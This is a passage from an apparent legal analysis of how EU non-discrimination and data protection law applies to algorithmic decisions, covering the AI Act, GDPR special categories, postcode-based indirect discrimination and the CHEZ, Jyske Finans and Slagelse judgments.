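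The court found that the police had breached the duty by failing to investigate whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased and did not need to, because an authority can breach the duty without discriminating against anyone. The duty to investigate is much closer to the impact assessment under the GDPR than to an ordinary discrimination claim, and the court found the police's data protection impact assessment deficient in the same judgment. But the duty comes from British legislation, and the EU directives impose no equivalent on companies.

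### A hiring model that nobody uses

Suppose an employer trains a model on ten years of job applications, discovers that it scores women lower, and abandons it. Something similar happened at Amazon. In 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that the company had built an experimental hiring tool from CVs received over ten years, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

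If Amazon's version is right, using the tool would not have been discrimination under the EU directives, because it rejected nobody, was not a criterion for any job, and could not have deterred any applicant. It could have been discrimination if the sources are right, because a recruiter who contacts the people at the top of a ranking treats those further down less favourably, even if he also considers other things. A woman ranked 40th might have lost an interview without knowing that the ranking existed.

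An employer might also run the model alongside its normal procedure and compare the results afterwards, without showing the scores to anyone who hires. This would probably not be discrimination either, because the applicants' chances would stay the same, but the employer would still be processing their personal data and would need a legal basis under the GDPR. If the employer instead sold the shelved model to another company that used it, the buyer would be the one treating applicants less favourably. Having only bought the software would not be a defence, because the buyer can be liable without having intended the result.

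It seems right that an employer does not discriminate if it tests a model, finds bias and shelves it. That is what an employer should do, and liability for the finding would give it a reason not to test. The weakness is that an employer that never tests also breaches nothing in the directives until it starts using the model, and by then it may be scoring thousands of applicants.

### The AI Act's checks before use

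The EU's AI Act addresses this weakness for the systems it classifies as high-risk, which include software for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness. Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination of the data used to train, validate and test such a system for "possible biases" that are likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law or to harm fundamental rights. Under point (g), the provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, or into service for its own purposes. (The Act also permits some use of sensitive data for this work, which a later section covers.)

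These duties apply even if no applicant has been rejected. Meding notes that the provider's technical documentation must also address potentially discriminatory impacts. But the Act generally does not apply to development and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service, so it would not make the shelved hiring model unlawful. A provider that wants to use or sell the model must first examine the data.

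Meding is sceptical about how much this will achieve. The Act does not define bias, and Article 10 concerns the data that go into a system, whereas most computer science research on fairness measures the outputs. Article 15(4) covers biased outputs, but only in systems that keep learning after release, where a biased output could become training data for the next one. Meding also argues that the rules do not address bias from design choices and that a provider may not know exactly how its customers will use the system.

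In the example of the electricity company's deposit, the company's records could be complete and correct, and its software could still find the same postcode. The residents would be disadvantaged by the company's decision to ask all of them for 1,000 euros. It is doubtful whether a model with a single rule would count as AI under the Act, but a more complicated one could raise the same problem. Article 10 also does not give a rejected applicant a claim to compensation. She would still have to sue under non-discrimination law, which Meding concludes still applies to the results.

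Article 27 requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before the first use, including which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm it could do to them. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, likewise expects banks and insurers to face these checks, whereas Meding describes the duty as one for public bodies only. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software does not have to make the assessment.

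A data protection impact assessment should in theory already consider discrimination. But according to a note that Alessandro Mantelero prepared for the European Commission's research ethics team, as reported by Rijo, organisations tend to fit other rights into the categories of data protection law and give them limited attention. The note proposes rating the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, without averaging the results. Excellent data security could then not offset a high risk of discrimination. The note advises applicants for EU research money and does not bind banks or employers.

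The duties for these high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. According to Rijo, the assessments under Article 27 now begin on 2 December 2027. The Article 10 duty to examine training data for hiring and credit systems should start on the same day, because Article 10 is in the same chapter of the Act and the Commission's proposal for the delay moved the two together. Until then, a company can train a hiring model on biased records and sell it without breaching either article.

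### Germany's draft reform

National legislators could add early duties, since the directives set only a minimum. Germany could do so now, as it is revising its General Equal Treatment Act for the law's twentieth anniversary. The federal government's draft of 7 May, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would extend the time for making a claim from two months to four. It would also set up a conciliation service at the federal anti-discrimination agency and widen the protection against sex discrimination in private contracts. None of its operative provisions mentions algorithms or AI.

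On 11 November, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) criticised this omission in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*. One of their examples is a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition system did not recognise him. They explain that such systems make more mistakes with marginalised groups, which the training data underrepresent.

The government almost certainly knew about the subject. In February 2023 AlgorithmWatch (2023), a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, demanded on behalf of 21 organisations that the act protect people against discrimination by partly and fully automated procedures. Two months later the anti-discrimination agency received a legal opinion on this question, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh's *Das Allgemeine Gleichbehandlungsgesetz und der Schutz vor Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*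 (2023). There are doubts even within the governing coalition. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Wir stärken den Diskriminierungsschutz* (2026), a press release welcoming the draft, the Social Democrat Helge Lindh said that AI places new demands on protection against discrimination and that parliament must discuss what else the act needs.

Parliament has been slow to pass the reform. The government wanted the main changes in force by 19 June 2026, the EU deadline for new rules on equality bodies, but *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Hausding, 2026) announced the first reading only for 11 June. According to *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz* (von Stosch, 2026), the Bundestag then referred the draft to its legal affairs committee, which held a public hearing on 5 October. It was still a draft when Lorch and Streitbörger wrote about it in November.

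Victims of algorithms still have some protection despite the omission. The existing act does not exempt an employer just because a computer made the decision, and the driver who lost access to his account could argue that the company disadvantaged him because of his ethnic origin. But the draft contains no duty to test the system before a driver depends on it. Its longer deadline will help people who know they were disadvantaged and need time to prepare a claim, but not a job applicant who never learns that software marked her down.

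## Protected grounds and special categories of data compared

The delivery driver whom facial recognition locked out of his account can point to a protected ground, because the Racial Equality Directive covers ethnic origin. If the company had instead blocked him because it had worked out that he belonged to a trade union, none of the four EU directives would cover that ground. However, trade union membership is a special category of data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so a controller may not process it unless an exception applies. A driver who gets fewer shifts because she is a woman can rely on sex as a protected ground, but the GDPR treats it as ordinary data.

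The table compares the lists. Its first column combines the four directives, which do not all cover the same areas of life. "No" means that a characteristic is missing from a closed list, and "Not named" means that it is missing from an open list, to which a court could still add it.

| Characteristic | EU directives | Article 21 Charter | Article 14 Convention | Article 9 GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
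| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Race and colour | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Not named | As health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes, and sex life |
| Health in general | No | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Genetic features | No | Yes | Not named | Yes |
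| Biometric data used to identify someone | No | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Political opinion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Language | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social origin, property, birth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Membership of a national minority | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place of residence | No | Not named | Not named | No |

### What each list leaves out

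*Data Protection and Discrimination in the Age of Pricing Algorithms* (Drechsler and Benito Sánchez, 2018) points out that sex and age are the main protected grounds missing from Article 9. It adds that information about age can sometimes count as health data, but information about sex generally cannot. The Convention does not name age, disability or sexual orientation, but the Strasbourg court has accepted each as an "other status".

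Trade union members can also rely on that phrase. In *Danilenkov* (2009), dockers in Kaliningrad complained that their employer had moved union members to lower-paid work after a strike, and the Strasbourg court found that Russia had failed to protect them against discrimination. The Court of Justice has less freedom when interpreting the directives. In *L.F.* (C-344/20, 2022), a case about a headscarf at a Belgian housing company, it held that "religion or belief" in the Employment Equality Directive does not include political or trade union beliefs. National law often fills such gaps. Chopin and Germaine found that all 27 member states prohibit discrimination on further grounds, and French and Belgian law both protect trade union members.

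Health data and disability overlap, but health data covers much more. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a Swedish parish volunteer wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court of Justice treated this as health data. An injured foot is not normally a disability, which the Court defines as a long-term limitation that hinders a person's participation in working life. In *Chacón Navas* (C-13/05, 2006), the Court held that dismissing a worker solely because of sickness did not breach the Employment Equality Directive, and it refused to add sickness to the directive's protected grounds by analogy. Hiring software that marked down an applicant for a broken foot would therefore use special category data, but would probably not discriminate against her under EU law.

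The directives also offer weak protection against discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. Gerards and Xenidis (2021), in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, warn that detailed profiling makes such discrimination more likely, for example when a system scores older women lower than both older men and younger women. In *Parris* (C-443/15, 2016), an Irish lecturer could not obtain a survivor's pension for his male partner because the scheme required a marriage or civil partnership before the age of 60, and Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after he had passed that age. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination. Article 9 avoids this problem because it applies even when only one special category of data is involved.

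An omission from Article 9 also matters less than an omission from the directives. Someone whose characteristic is not listed in the directives has no claim under them, but the rest of the GDPR still protects personal data that Article 9 does not list. Alice's postcode is in none of the four lists, but the electricity company must still have a legal basis for using it, tell her the purpose and consider her objection.

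The rules for ordinary personal data can also prevent discrimination. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers buying tickets online to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and the association Mousse objected. The Court of Justice held in January 2025 (C-394/23) that the company did not need a customer's title to sell a train ticket. It added that customers' rights could outweigh the company's interest in personalised messages, particularly because of the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity. A title is not a special category of data, and the association did not have to show that the company had treated anybody worse.

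Controllers find it much harder to justify processing data that belong to a special category. The electricity company would most likely rely on a contract or a legitimate interest as its legal basis, but neither lifts the prohibition in Article 9. It would normally need the customer's explicit consent, although other exceptions exist, such as processing that a law permits for a substantial public interest. Article 22(4) allows only these two exceptions for solely automated decisions based on special categories of data.

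### Why the lists differ

The special categories cover information that is dangerous to reveal. Before the Second World War, the Dutch population registers recorded people's religion, which later helped the German occupiers find and deport Jews. Trade union membership can also be dangerous to reveal. The Consulting Association, a British organisation, kept secret files on more than 3,000 construction workers, many of them active trade unionists. Building companies paid to check job applicants against these files until the data protection authority seized them in 2009.

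The Council of Europe's first data protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, already had a short list of special categories of data. According to its explanatory report, the harm from using data generally depends on the context, but processing some types of data is likely to cause harm whatever the context. This helps to explain why sex and age are missing from the list. Most people cannot hide their sex or age from an employer who meets them, and if the list included these, almost every customer file would contain special category data.

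The protected grounds are characteristics for which people have long suffered disadvantage, whether or not those characteristics are visible. The right to equal pay for women, which the European Economic Community's founding treaty already required in 1957, never depended on keeping a person's sex secret. This history explains why the grounds were chosen better than it explains who can sue, because most of them also protect people outside the historically disadvantaged group. A man can complain of sex discrimination, and an applicant of 25 can complain that an employer prefers people of 50.

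This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation are in both the directives and Article 9, and revealing them is dangerous partly because other people may discriminate. Drechsler and Benito Sánchez attribute the extra protection of sensitive data to its close connection to several fundamental rights, not only privacy. But the contrast does explain why some characteristics, such as trade union membership and sex, appear in only one of them.

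The EU treaties also limit what non-discrimination legislation can cover. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Council to act against discrimination on the six grounds that the directives already cover: age, disability, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and racial or ethnic origin. The EU could not use Article 19 to prohibit discrimination by property or postcode even if every government wanted to. The Charter's longer list of grounds restricts what the EU and the member states may do, but it gives the EU no new powers to legislate.

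Article 19 also requires the European Parliament's consent and unanimity in the Council. The GDPR is based on Article 16, under which a qualified majority in the Council is enough. Austria voted against the GDPR in 2016 and has still had to apply it since 2018, whereas the same vote would have blocked an equality directive.

### The gaps outside employment

All six grounds in the directives apply at work. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) confirms that outside work and vocational training, only racial or ethnic origin has broad protection, which extends to healthcare and housing. Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation are protected only in work and vocational training. EU law also covers sex in goods and services and, under an older directive, in statutory social security, but not in education.

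In *Test-Achats* (C-236/09, 2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. Insurers had to stop doing so in new contracts from 21 December 2012, but a car insurer may still charge a driver of 20 more than a driver of 40 without breaching any of the four directives.

Gerards and Xenidis call the missing protection in goods and services "a massive gap", because companies increasingly use algorithms to profile people and target them with offers. They also criticise the exceptions for media, advertising and education in the directive on sex discrimination in goods and services. They cite an American experiment in which researchers placed neutral job advertisements on Facebook and let its software choose the audience. In the most extreme cases, 85% of the people who saw an advertisement for supermarket cashiers were women,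 and 90% of those who saw one for lumberjacks were men. The employment directive at least gives job applicants a legal argument against such targeting. If the software distributed advertisements for university courses in the same way, that directive would help only if the course counted as vocational training, and the directive on goods and services would not help at all.

On 2 July 2008, the Commission proposed a directive that would close most of this gap. It would prohibit discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment*, 2025). A Commission spokesperson told Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) that the directive would fill "a major gap". EU governments had still not agreed on it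 after more than 17 years of discussion.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It reversed that decision in July after strong protest, according to Devuyst (2025), who still considered adoption unlikely. The Commission told ministers in a letter that it had taken account of support from the Parliament and a large majority of member states, and that the proposal was among its priority files for 2026.

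Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic were still preventing agreement on 1 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* (2025). The Council's progress report lists objections without attributing them to particular countries. They concern national powers over education and social protection, the cost of adjustments for people with disabilities, and legal clarity. One delegation wanted to remove social protection and education from the directive altogether, which would leave out automated decisions by welfare agencies. Germany's position is odd, because its own equal treatment act already prohibits discrimination on most of these grounds in many everyday contracts.

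The proposal has made little visible progress since. Ministers received only an update on it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs Council (Social policy)* (2026). On 4 November, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing legislation that had failed to win enough support from the Parliament and the Council. Bonini's *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (2026) reports 18 such proposals, and the future of the equal treatment directive depends on whether it is one of them.

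### How inference widens the special categories

The list in Article 9 is closed, but the Court of Justice has interpreted its wording broadly. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The director of an environmental organisation refused to submit one. In C-184/20 (2022) the Court held that readers could deduce the director's sexual orientation from the partner's name, so publishing the name was processing of a special category of data, even though the declaration contained no question about sexual orientation.

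In C-252/21 (2023), a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court applied similar reasoning to browsing. Meta collected data about Facebook users' activities on other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. If a user visits or registers with a dating app for gay men or a political party's website, the data can reveal something that Article 9 protects. The Court held that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether Meta was looking for it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

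A probable inference can also be enough to bring data into a special category. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), customers had ordered medicines from a German pharmacy through Amazon. The medicines were pharmacy-only but required no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The Court held that the orders were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer.

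Non-discrimination law is less settled on mistaken inferences. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a mistaken belief that he is Muslim discriminates by assumption. According to the European Commission's 2026 report, the Court of Justice has not yet expressly dealt with such cases, although 19 member states appear to prohibit this kind of discrimination and the European Court of Human Rights has recognised it. An algorithm can easily make the same mistake, and under the *Meta* judgment Article 9 protects the applicant even if the algorithm is wrong about him.

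Drechsler and Benito Sánchez concluded in 2018, before these three judgments, that "clear proxies" for sensitive data already had special protection. The judgments support that conclusion but do not specify how clear a proxy must be, and none concerns what an address reveals. If an ethnic minority makes up 5% of a country's population but 90% of the residents of one postcode, a guess that a resident there belongs to the minority has a 90% chance of being right. In a second postcode, where the minority makes up 10% of residents, the same guess has only a 10% chance of being right, even though the minority's share is twice the national figure. If a probable inference is enough, the first postcode might reveal ethnic origin, but the second seems unlikely to.

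There is a strong practical argument against treating even the first postcode as a special category in itself. The electricity company needs Alice's address to supply her and send her bills. If the address revealed her ethnic origin, the contract would no longer be a sufficient basis for storing it, and the company would need her explicit consent. So would every online shop that delivered to the area. Residents would then find it harder than people in neighbouring areas to buy ordinary things, a result that a court would probably try to avoid.

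A court could also distinguish Alice's case from the earlier judgments. A partner's name, a visit to a website and an order for medicine are all information about what one person has done or whom she lives with, while a postcode shows only what is common among the people around her. But this distinction cannot settle every case, because a controller can use a statistic about a group to make a claim about a person. The Austrian postal company did this when it guessed people's political leanings, and Austrian courts treated those guesses as data about political opinions.

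The most workable test is probably what the company does with the postcode. If it combines Alice's address with census figures and adds "probably of Turkish origin" to her file, it processes data revealing ethnic origin, whether or not the label is right. It does not process such data if it uses the postcode only to deliver electricity. The deposit rule is harder to classify, because the software uses the postcode to predict unpaid debts and never produces a label. Alice could argue that Article 9 applies because *Meta* made the company's aim irrelevant. The company could reply that nobody learns anything about her origin from the calculation. The company's reply seems stronger on the present case law, but it means that a model can disadvantage an ethnic minority without processing data about ethnic origin under Article 9.

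An early version of the Digital Omnibus, which leaked in November 2025, would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. That would have undone much of this case law. The Commission dropped the idea before it published its proposal.

### Two rules that use special categories as grounds

In a few places, EU legislation uses the list of special categories as if it were a list of protected grounds. For example, Article 11(3) of Directive 2016/680, the data protection directive for police and prosecutors, prohibits "profiling that results in discrimination" against people on the basis of special categories of data. Article 9 of the GDPR governs whether a controller may use sensitive data, whereas this prohibition also depends on how the profiling affects people. It has no exception for a human decision-maker, so the police cannot avoid it by having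 an officer approve the computer's result.

The directive takes its list from data protection law, so it has the same gaps. Article 11(3) covers a police profile that discriminates against trade unionists, which the equality directives do not, but it omits sex and age. It also does not clearly cover a risk score that relies on a suspect's postcode, since that again depends on whether the postcode reveals ethnic origin. A decision to send more patrols to a neighbourhood is outside the rule because it does not profile an identified person.

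The Court of Justice went further in its judgment on air passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022). Under Directive 2016/681, airlines give the authorities booking records, including travel dates, payment details and seat numbers. Computers check the records against police databases and preset criteria to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Article 6(4) forbids basing these criteria on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual life or sexual orientation. This list closely follows the special categories of data.

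A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law that implemented the directive. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the ban covers indirect as well as direct discrimination. If the authorities flagged everyone who paid cash at certain travel agencies, and most customers of those agencies belonged to one ethnic minority, the rule could be unlawful even if no booking record revealed anyone's origin. In its passage on indirect discrimination, the Court did not mention the objective justification that an employer or an electricity company could offer.

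The judgment also excluded self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weight without human intervention and review. The Court was concerned that people might be unable to find out why such a system had selected a passenger, and so could not challenge the result. Errors were already common with existing methods. In 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six passengers flagged by the automated comparison were false matches.

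This combination of the two laws gives passengers more protection than either list alone. A trade unionist is protected against indirect discrimination, which she would not be at work under the Employment Equality Directive, and a member of an ethnic minority does not have to prove that the authorities processed data about her origin. Sex and age are again missing from Article 6(4). But the authorities apply EU law when they screen passengers, so the Charter binds them, and a woman selected by the criteria because of her sex could rely on its Article 21.

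## When a neighbourhood stands in for ethnic origin

No comparable ban covers electricity companies, so anyone challenging the postcode rule must rely on the ordinary law of indirect discrimination in the Racial Equality Directive. A postcode is a neutral criterion, so the argument is about whether the rule puts an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage and, if it does, whether the company can justify it, and both questions depend heavily on numbers.

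### Counting who pays

Suppose the company has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and it demands the high deposit from all 1,000 customers in one poor postcode. If 600 of the customers in that postcode belong to the minority, the rule affects 60% of all minority customers but only 4.4% of the others (400 of 9,000). If only 100 do, it affects 10% of both groups.

The poverty and the deposit are the same in both cases, but only the first suggests indirect discrimination. The table adds a case between the two. The next section discusses whether poverty should be a protected ground.

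| Minority customers in the postcode | Share of minority customers who pay | Share of other customers who pay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 4.4% | 13.5 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 7.8% | 3.9 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 1 |

With 300 minority customers in the postcode, 70% of the people who pay belong to the majority, yet a minority customer is almost four times as likely to have to pay as a majority customer. So a rule can disadvantage a minority even if most people in the area do not belong to it. A rule can also affect both groups equally when most people in the area do belong to the minority. If 6,000 of the company's 10,000 customers belonged to the minority, including 600 of the 1,000 in the postcode, 10% of each group would pay.

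The Court of Justice has never fixed how large the difference must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97, 1999), a sex discrimination case, a British rule allowed only employees with two years' service to complain of unfair dismissal. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court thought this gap did not appear considerable enough, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A ratio of 13.5 should be enough for any court if the claimant can obtain the figures, which is often difficult.

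In 2015 the American news organisation ProPublica investigated the Princeton Review, which priced its online tutoring by where the customer lived. Custers (2023) reports in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy* that customers with an Asian background were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price, probably without anyone intending it. Custers calls this indirect discrimination. Under EU law that conclusion would be premature, because the company could still try to justify its prices, for example by differences in local costs. A claim of indirect discrimination also does not depend on poverty, since ProPublica found higher prices in wealthy areas too.

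### Whether the deposit is justified

The Court interprets the justification strictly. According to the lawyer Susheela Math (2026), in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, the measure must be effective in achieving a legitimate aim, and there must be no less intrusive alternative. Even then, it must not disproportionately harm the legitimate interests of the people it affects.

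In the example, 5% of the 1,000 customers in the postcode leave an average debt of 1,000 euros, so the company loses 50,000 euros. Preventing this loss is a legitimate aim. The deposit is effective, since it covers the average debt in full, whereas the ordinary deposit of 100 euros would cover a tenth of it. But the company holds a million euros to secure 50,000, and 950,000 of that million comes from people who will pay their bills. If it spread the loss over all 10,000 customers, each would pay 5 euros.

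The company has less intrusive ways to keep customers elsewhere from covering debts in this postcode, and Alice is no more responsible for those debts than they are. It could accept proof of a clean payment record instead of the high deposit, or bill new customers monthly so that debts stay small. It could also install prepayment meters, although people who run out of credit would then lose their electricity. Requiring a flat 1,000 euro deposit from everyone, with no chance to show a good record, would probably fail the test.

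If only 100 of the residents belonged to the minority, the company would not have to justify the deposit under the directive, even though the deposit would be just as excessive.

### Electricity meters out of reach

In *CHEZ* (C-83/14), in July 2015, the Court considered an electricity company's practice in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The company had put all the district's meters on poles, six to seven metres above the ground. Elsewhere it installed them at about 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. The company said it wanted to stop people from tampering with meters and tapping the network. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district, complained that she could not check her consumption and suspected that her bills were too high.

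The Court held that the directive protected Nikolova even though she was not Roma, because it prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds of ethnic origin without requiring that the origin be the victim's own. If the company raised the meters because Roma lived in the district, that discrimination affected Nikolova as much as her Roma neighbours.

Alice's case depends on her neighbours' ethnic origin rather than her own. If 600 of the 1,000 residents belong to the minority, the other 400 pay the same deposit for the same reason, and after *CHEZ* they can probably challenge it too, including Alice if she does not belong to the minority. If only 100 residents belong to the minority, even they have no claim.

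The Court left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. It would be direct if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The company had claimed that mainly Roma were responsible for the tampering, and it offered no proof of the tampering, saying it was common knowledge. The Court said such statements could suggest that the practice rested on ethnic stereotypes. The company would then have to show that its practice had nothing to do with most of the residents being Roma.

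Apart from narrow exceptions, a company cannot justify direct ethnic discrimination with a legitimate aim. If the discrimination was only indirect, the company could rely on preventing fraud and keeping the network safe. But the Bulgarian equality body reported that other electricity companies had found different ways to prevent tampering and had moved their meters back down. The Court added that the practice could be disproportionate even without an alternative, because it stopped residents from monitoring their consumption and was offensive and stigmatising, treating everyone in the district as a potential thief whether or not anybody had tampered with their meter.

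The deposit rule also burdens people for what some of their neighbours did, but direct discrimination would be harder to prove. Software selected the postcode because of unpaid debts, and nobody at the company mentioned ethnic origin. Proof could become easier if a manager later noticed the residents' ethnic origin and kept the rule because he believed that people of that origin do not pay. Under *CHEZ*, the reasons for keeping a practice count as well as the reasons for introducing it.

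### Country of birth on its own

Two years later the Court was much less generous. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his Danish-born partner for a loan to buy a car. The lender, Jyske Finans, asked him, but not his partner, for a copy of his passport or residence permit. Its rules required extra proof of identity from anyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The lender said this was because of its duties to prevent money laundering. The Danish equality board awarded Huskic 10,000 kroner.

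In *Jyske Finans* (C-668/15, 2017) the Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that ethnic origin depends on a combination of factors, such as nationality, religion, language and cultural background. Country of birth can be one of these factors but is not enough by itself, because a country may have more than one ethnic group.

This explains the finding on direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination should have been easier to establish, since it requires a neutral criterion. Huskic's side argued that the rule favoured people of Danish ethnic origin over everyone else, but the Court wanted a more specific comparison showing that the rule put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

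The judgment created a problem for claimants in mixed neighbourhoods. If the 600 minority customers in the postcode had roots in ten different countries, the company could argue that they were not one ethnic group and that Alice could not count them together. A claimant would have needed separate figures for at least one of the groups. *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (De Vries and Ganty, 2026) reports that scholars widely criticised this approach for ignoring how migrants experience exclusion.

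### Denmark's "transformation areas"

The Court had a chance to reconsider in *Slagelse* (C-417/23), a case about Danish public housing. Danish law classifies a housing area as "vulnerable" if it meets two of four criteria concerning employment, crime, education and income. If more than half of the residents are also "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", the area is a "parallel society". After five years in that category it becomes a "transformation area". Until 2021, the official terms for these last two categories were "ghetto" and "hard ghetto".

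In a transformation area, public family housing must shrink to 40% of all homes by 1 January 2030. The municipality and the housing association can sell, demolish or convert buildings to reach this share, and tenants may lose their leases. Greco notes in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU* that municipalities must offer these tenants another home and pay the related costs. Vulnerable areas do not have to reduce their public housing.

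Suppose two areas have the same unemployment and average income, but for the last five years 49% of residents in one and 51% in the other have counted as non-Western. Under the Danish law, only people in the second area risk losing their homes. The law uses residents' background to decide which poor areas to treat more harshly, whereas the electricity company's rule applies to a poor postcode whoever lives there.

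"Western" covers the EU and a list of other countries, including Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. Every other country counts as non-Western. Even a Danish citizen born in Denmark can count as a descendant if neither parent was both a Danish citizen and born in Denmark. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* (López Zurita, 2026), the vast majority of the people affected in the case were Danish citizens. The officials did not look at tenants' origin when choosing who had to leave.

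Tenants from Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen challenged the measures, and the Eastern High Court asked the Court of Justice whether they amounted to ethnic discrimination. The Danish government relied on *Jyske Finans*. As Math summarises the government's position, the category depended only on birth and citizenship and covered 88% of the world's population, who have no ethnic characteristics in common.

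Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court before it gave judgment, rejected this argument in February 2025. In her view, people in the non-Western group did not need to share an ethnicity. The Danish legislature grouped them together because it perceived them as lacking the characteristics of Westerners, which made the category a division between "us" and "them". She concluded that the law discriminated directly. She also doubted that integration could justify it, because a law that stigmatises people makes it harder for them to find work and gain respect.

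### The Court's answer and its critics

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a more cautious answer on 18 December 2025. According to its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Danish court must decide whether the law is truly based on the ethnic origin of most residents in the areas concerned. If it is, and if those residents are worse off than people in comparable areas, the discrimination is direct. The Court considered vulnerable areas comparable, and it treated a higher risk of losing a lease as less favourable treatment in itself, even if the tenant has not been evicted.

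The Court kept the rule that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. But it found the Danish category more complex because it combined a person's own birthplace with the parents' birthplaces and nationalities and a division of countries into two groups. It also held that a category can be linked to ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups. National courts may consider the documents that preceded the law, some of which explicitly mentioned Denmark's changing "ethnic composition". As in *CHEZ*, tenants outside the targeted group can also be protected.

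If the Danish court finds no direct discrimination, it must consider indirect discrimination. On this question the Court departed more clearly from *Jyske Finans*, holding that the disadvantage need not fall on a single ethnic group. Alice could therefore count neighbours of Turkish, Somali and Lebanese origin together, if she could show that the deposit disadvantaged people from these groups.

The Court accepted that social cohesion and the integration of people from outside the EU are legitimate aims. But a measure must pursue its aim consistently, and Denmark does not reduce public housing in areas with similar social problems and fewer non-Western residents. The national court must also weigh the aim against the harm. The Court calls the loss of a home "a most extreme form of interference" with the right to respect for the home (*CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment*, extracts published by the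 EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2025). A deposit of 1,000 euros is far less serious, so a court would probably be less strict with the electricity company when weighing the harm.

De Vries and Ganty thought that this guidance left the Danish court very little room to deny direct discrimination. They objected mainly to the requirement of several factors, because in practice a surname or a nationality may be enough for somebody to treat a person as foreign. States could therefore design exclusionary rules around one such feature and escape the prohibition of direct discrimination. The same problem could arise with a hiring model that gives a low score to one country of birth, although after *Slagelse* a rejected applicant would have a better chance of proving indirect discrimination.

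They also found it confusing that the Court discussed indirect discrimination at all. If a national court decided that the category "non-Western" had nothing to do with ethnic origin, it would be unclear which ethnic group could be at a particular disadvantage. López Zurita welcomed the departure from *Jyske Finans* but likewise thought that more clarity would have helped the national court.

In *When Context Disappears*, Atalay (2026) criticises the Court for treating the loss of homes and the stigma as separate harms. In Atalay's account, the stigma served to justify selling non-profit housing to private developers. When Schackenborgvænge, part of Ringparken, was due for sale, tenants could have to show a certain income and no recent criminal record to stay. Atalay fears that other governments could now use housing policy against minorities in the name of integration. The Court required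 such policies to be proportionate, but that protects tenants only if national courts apply the requirement strictly.

### The Danish Supreme Court's ruling

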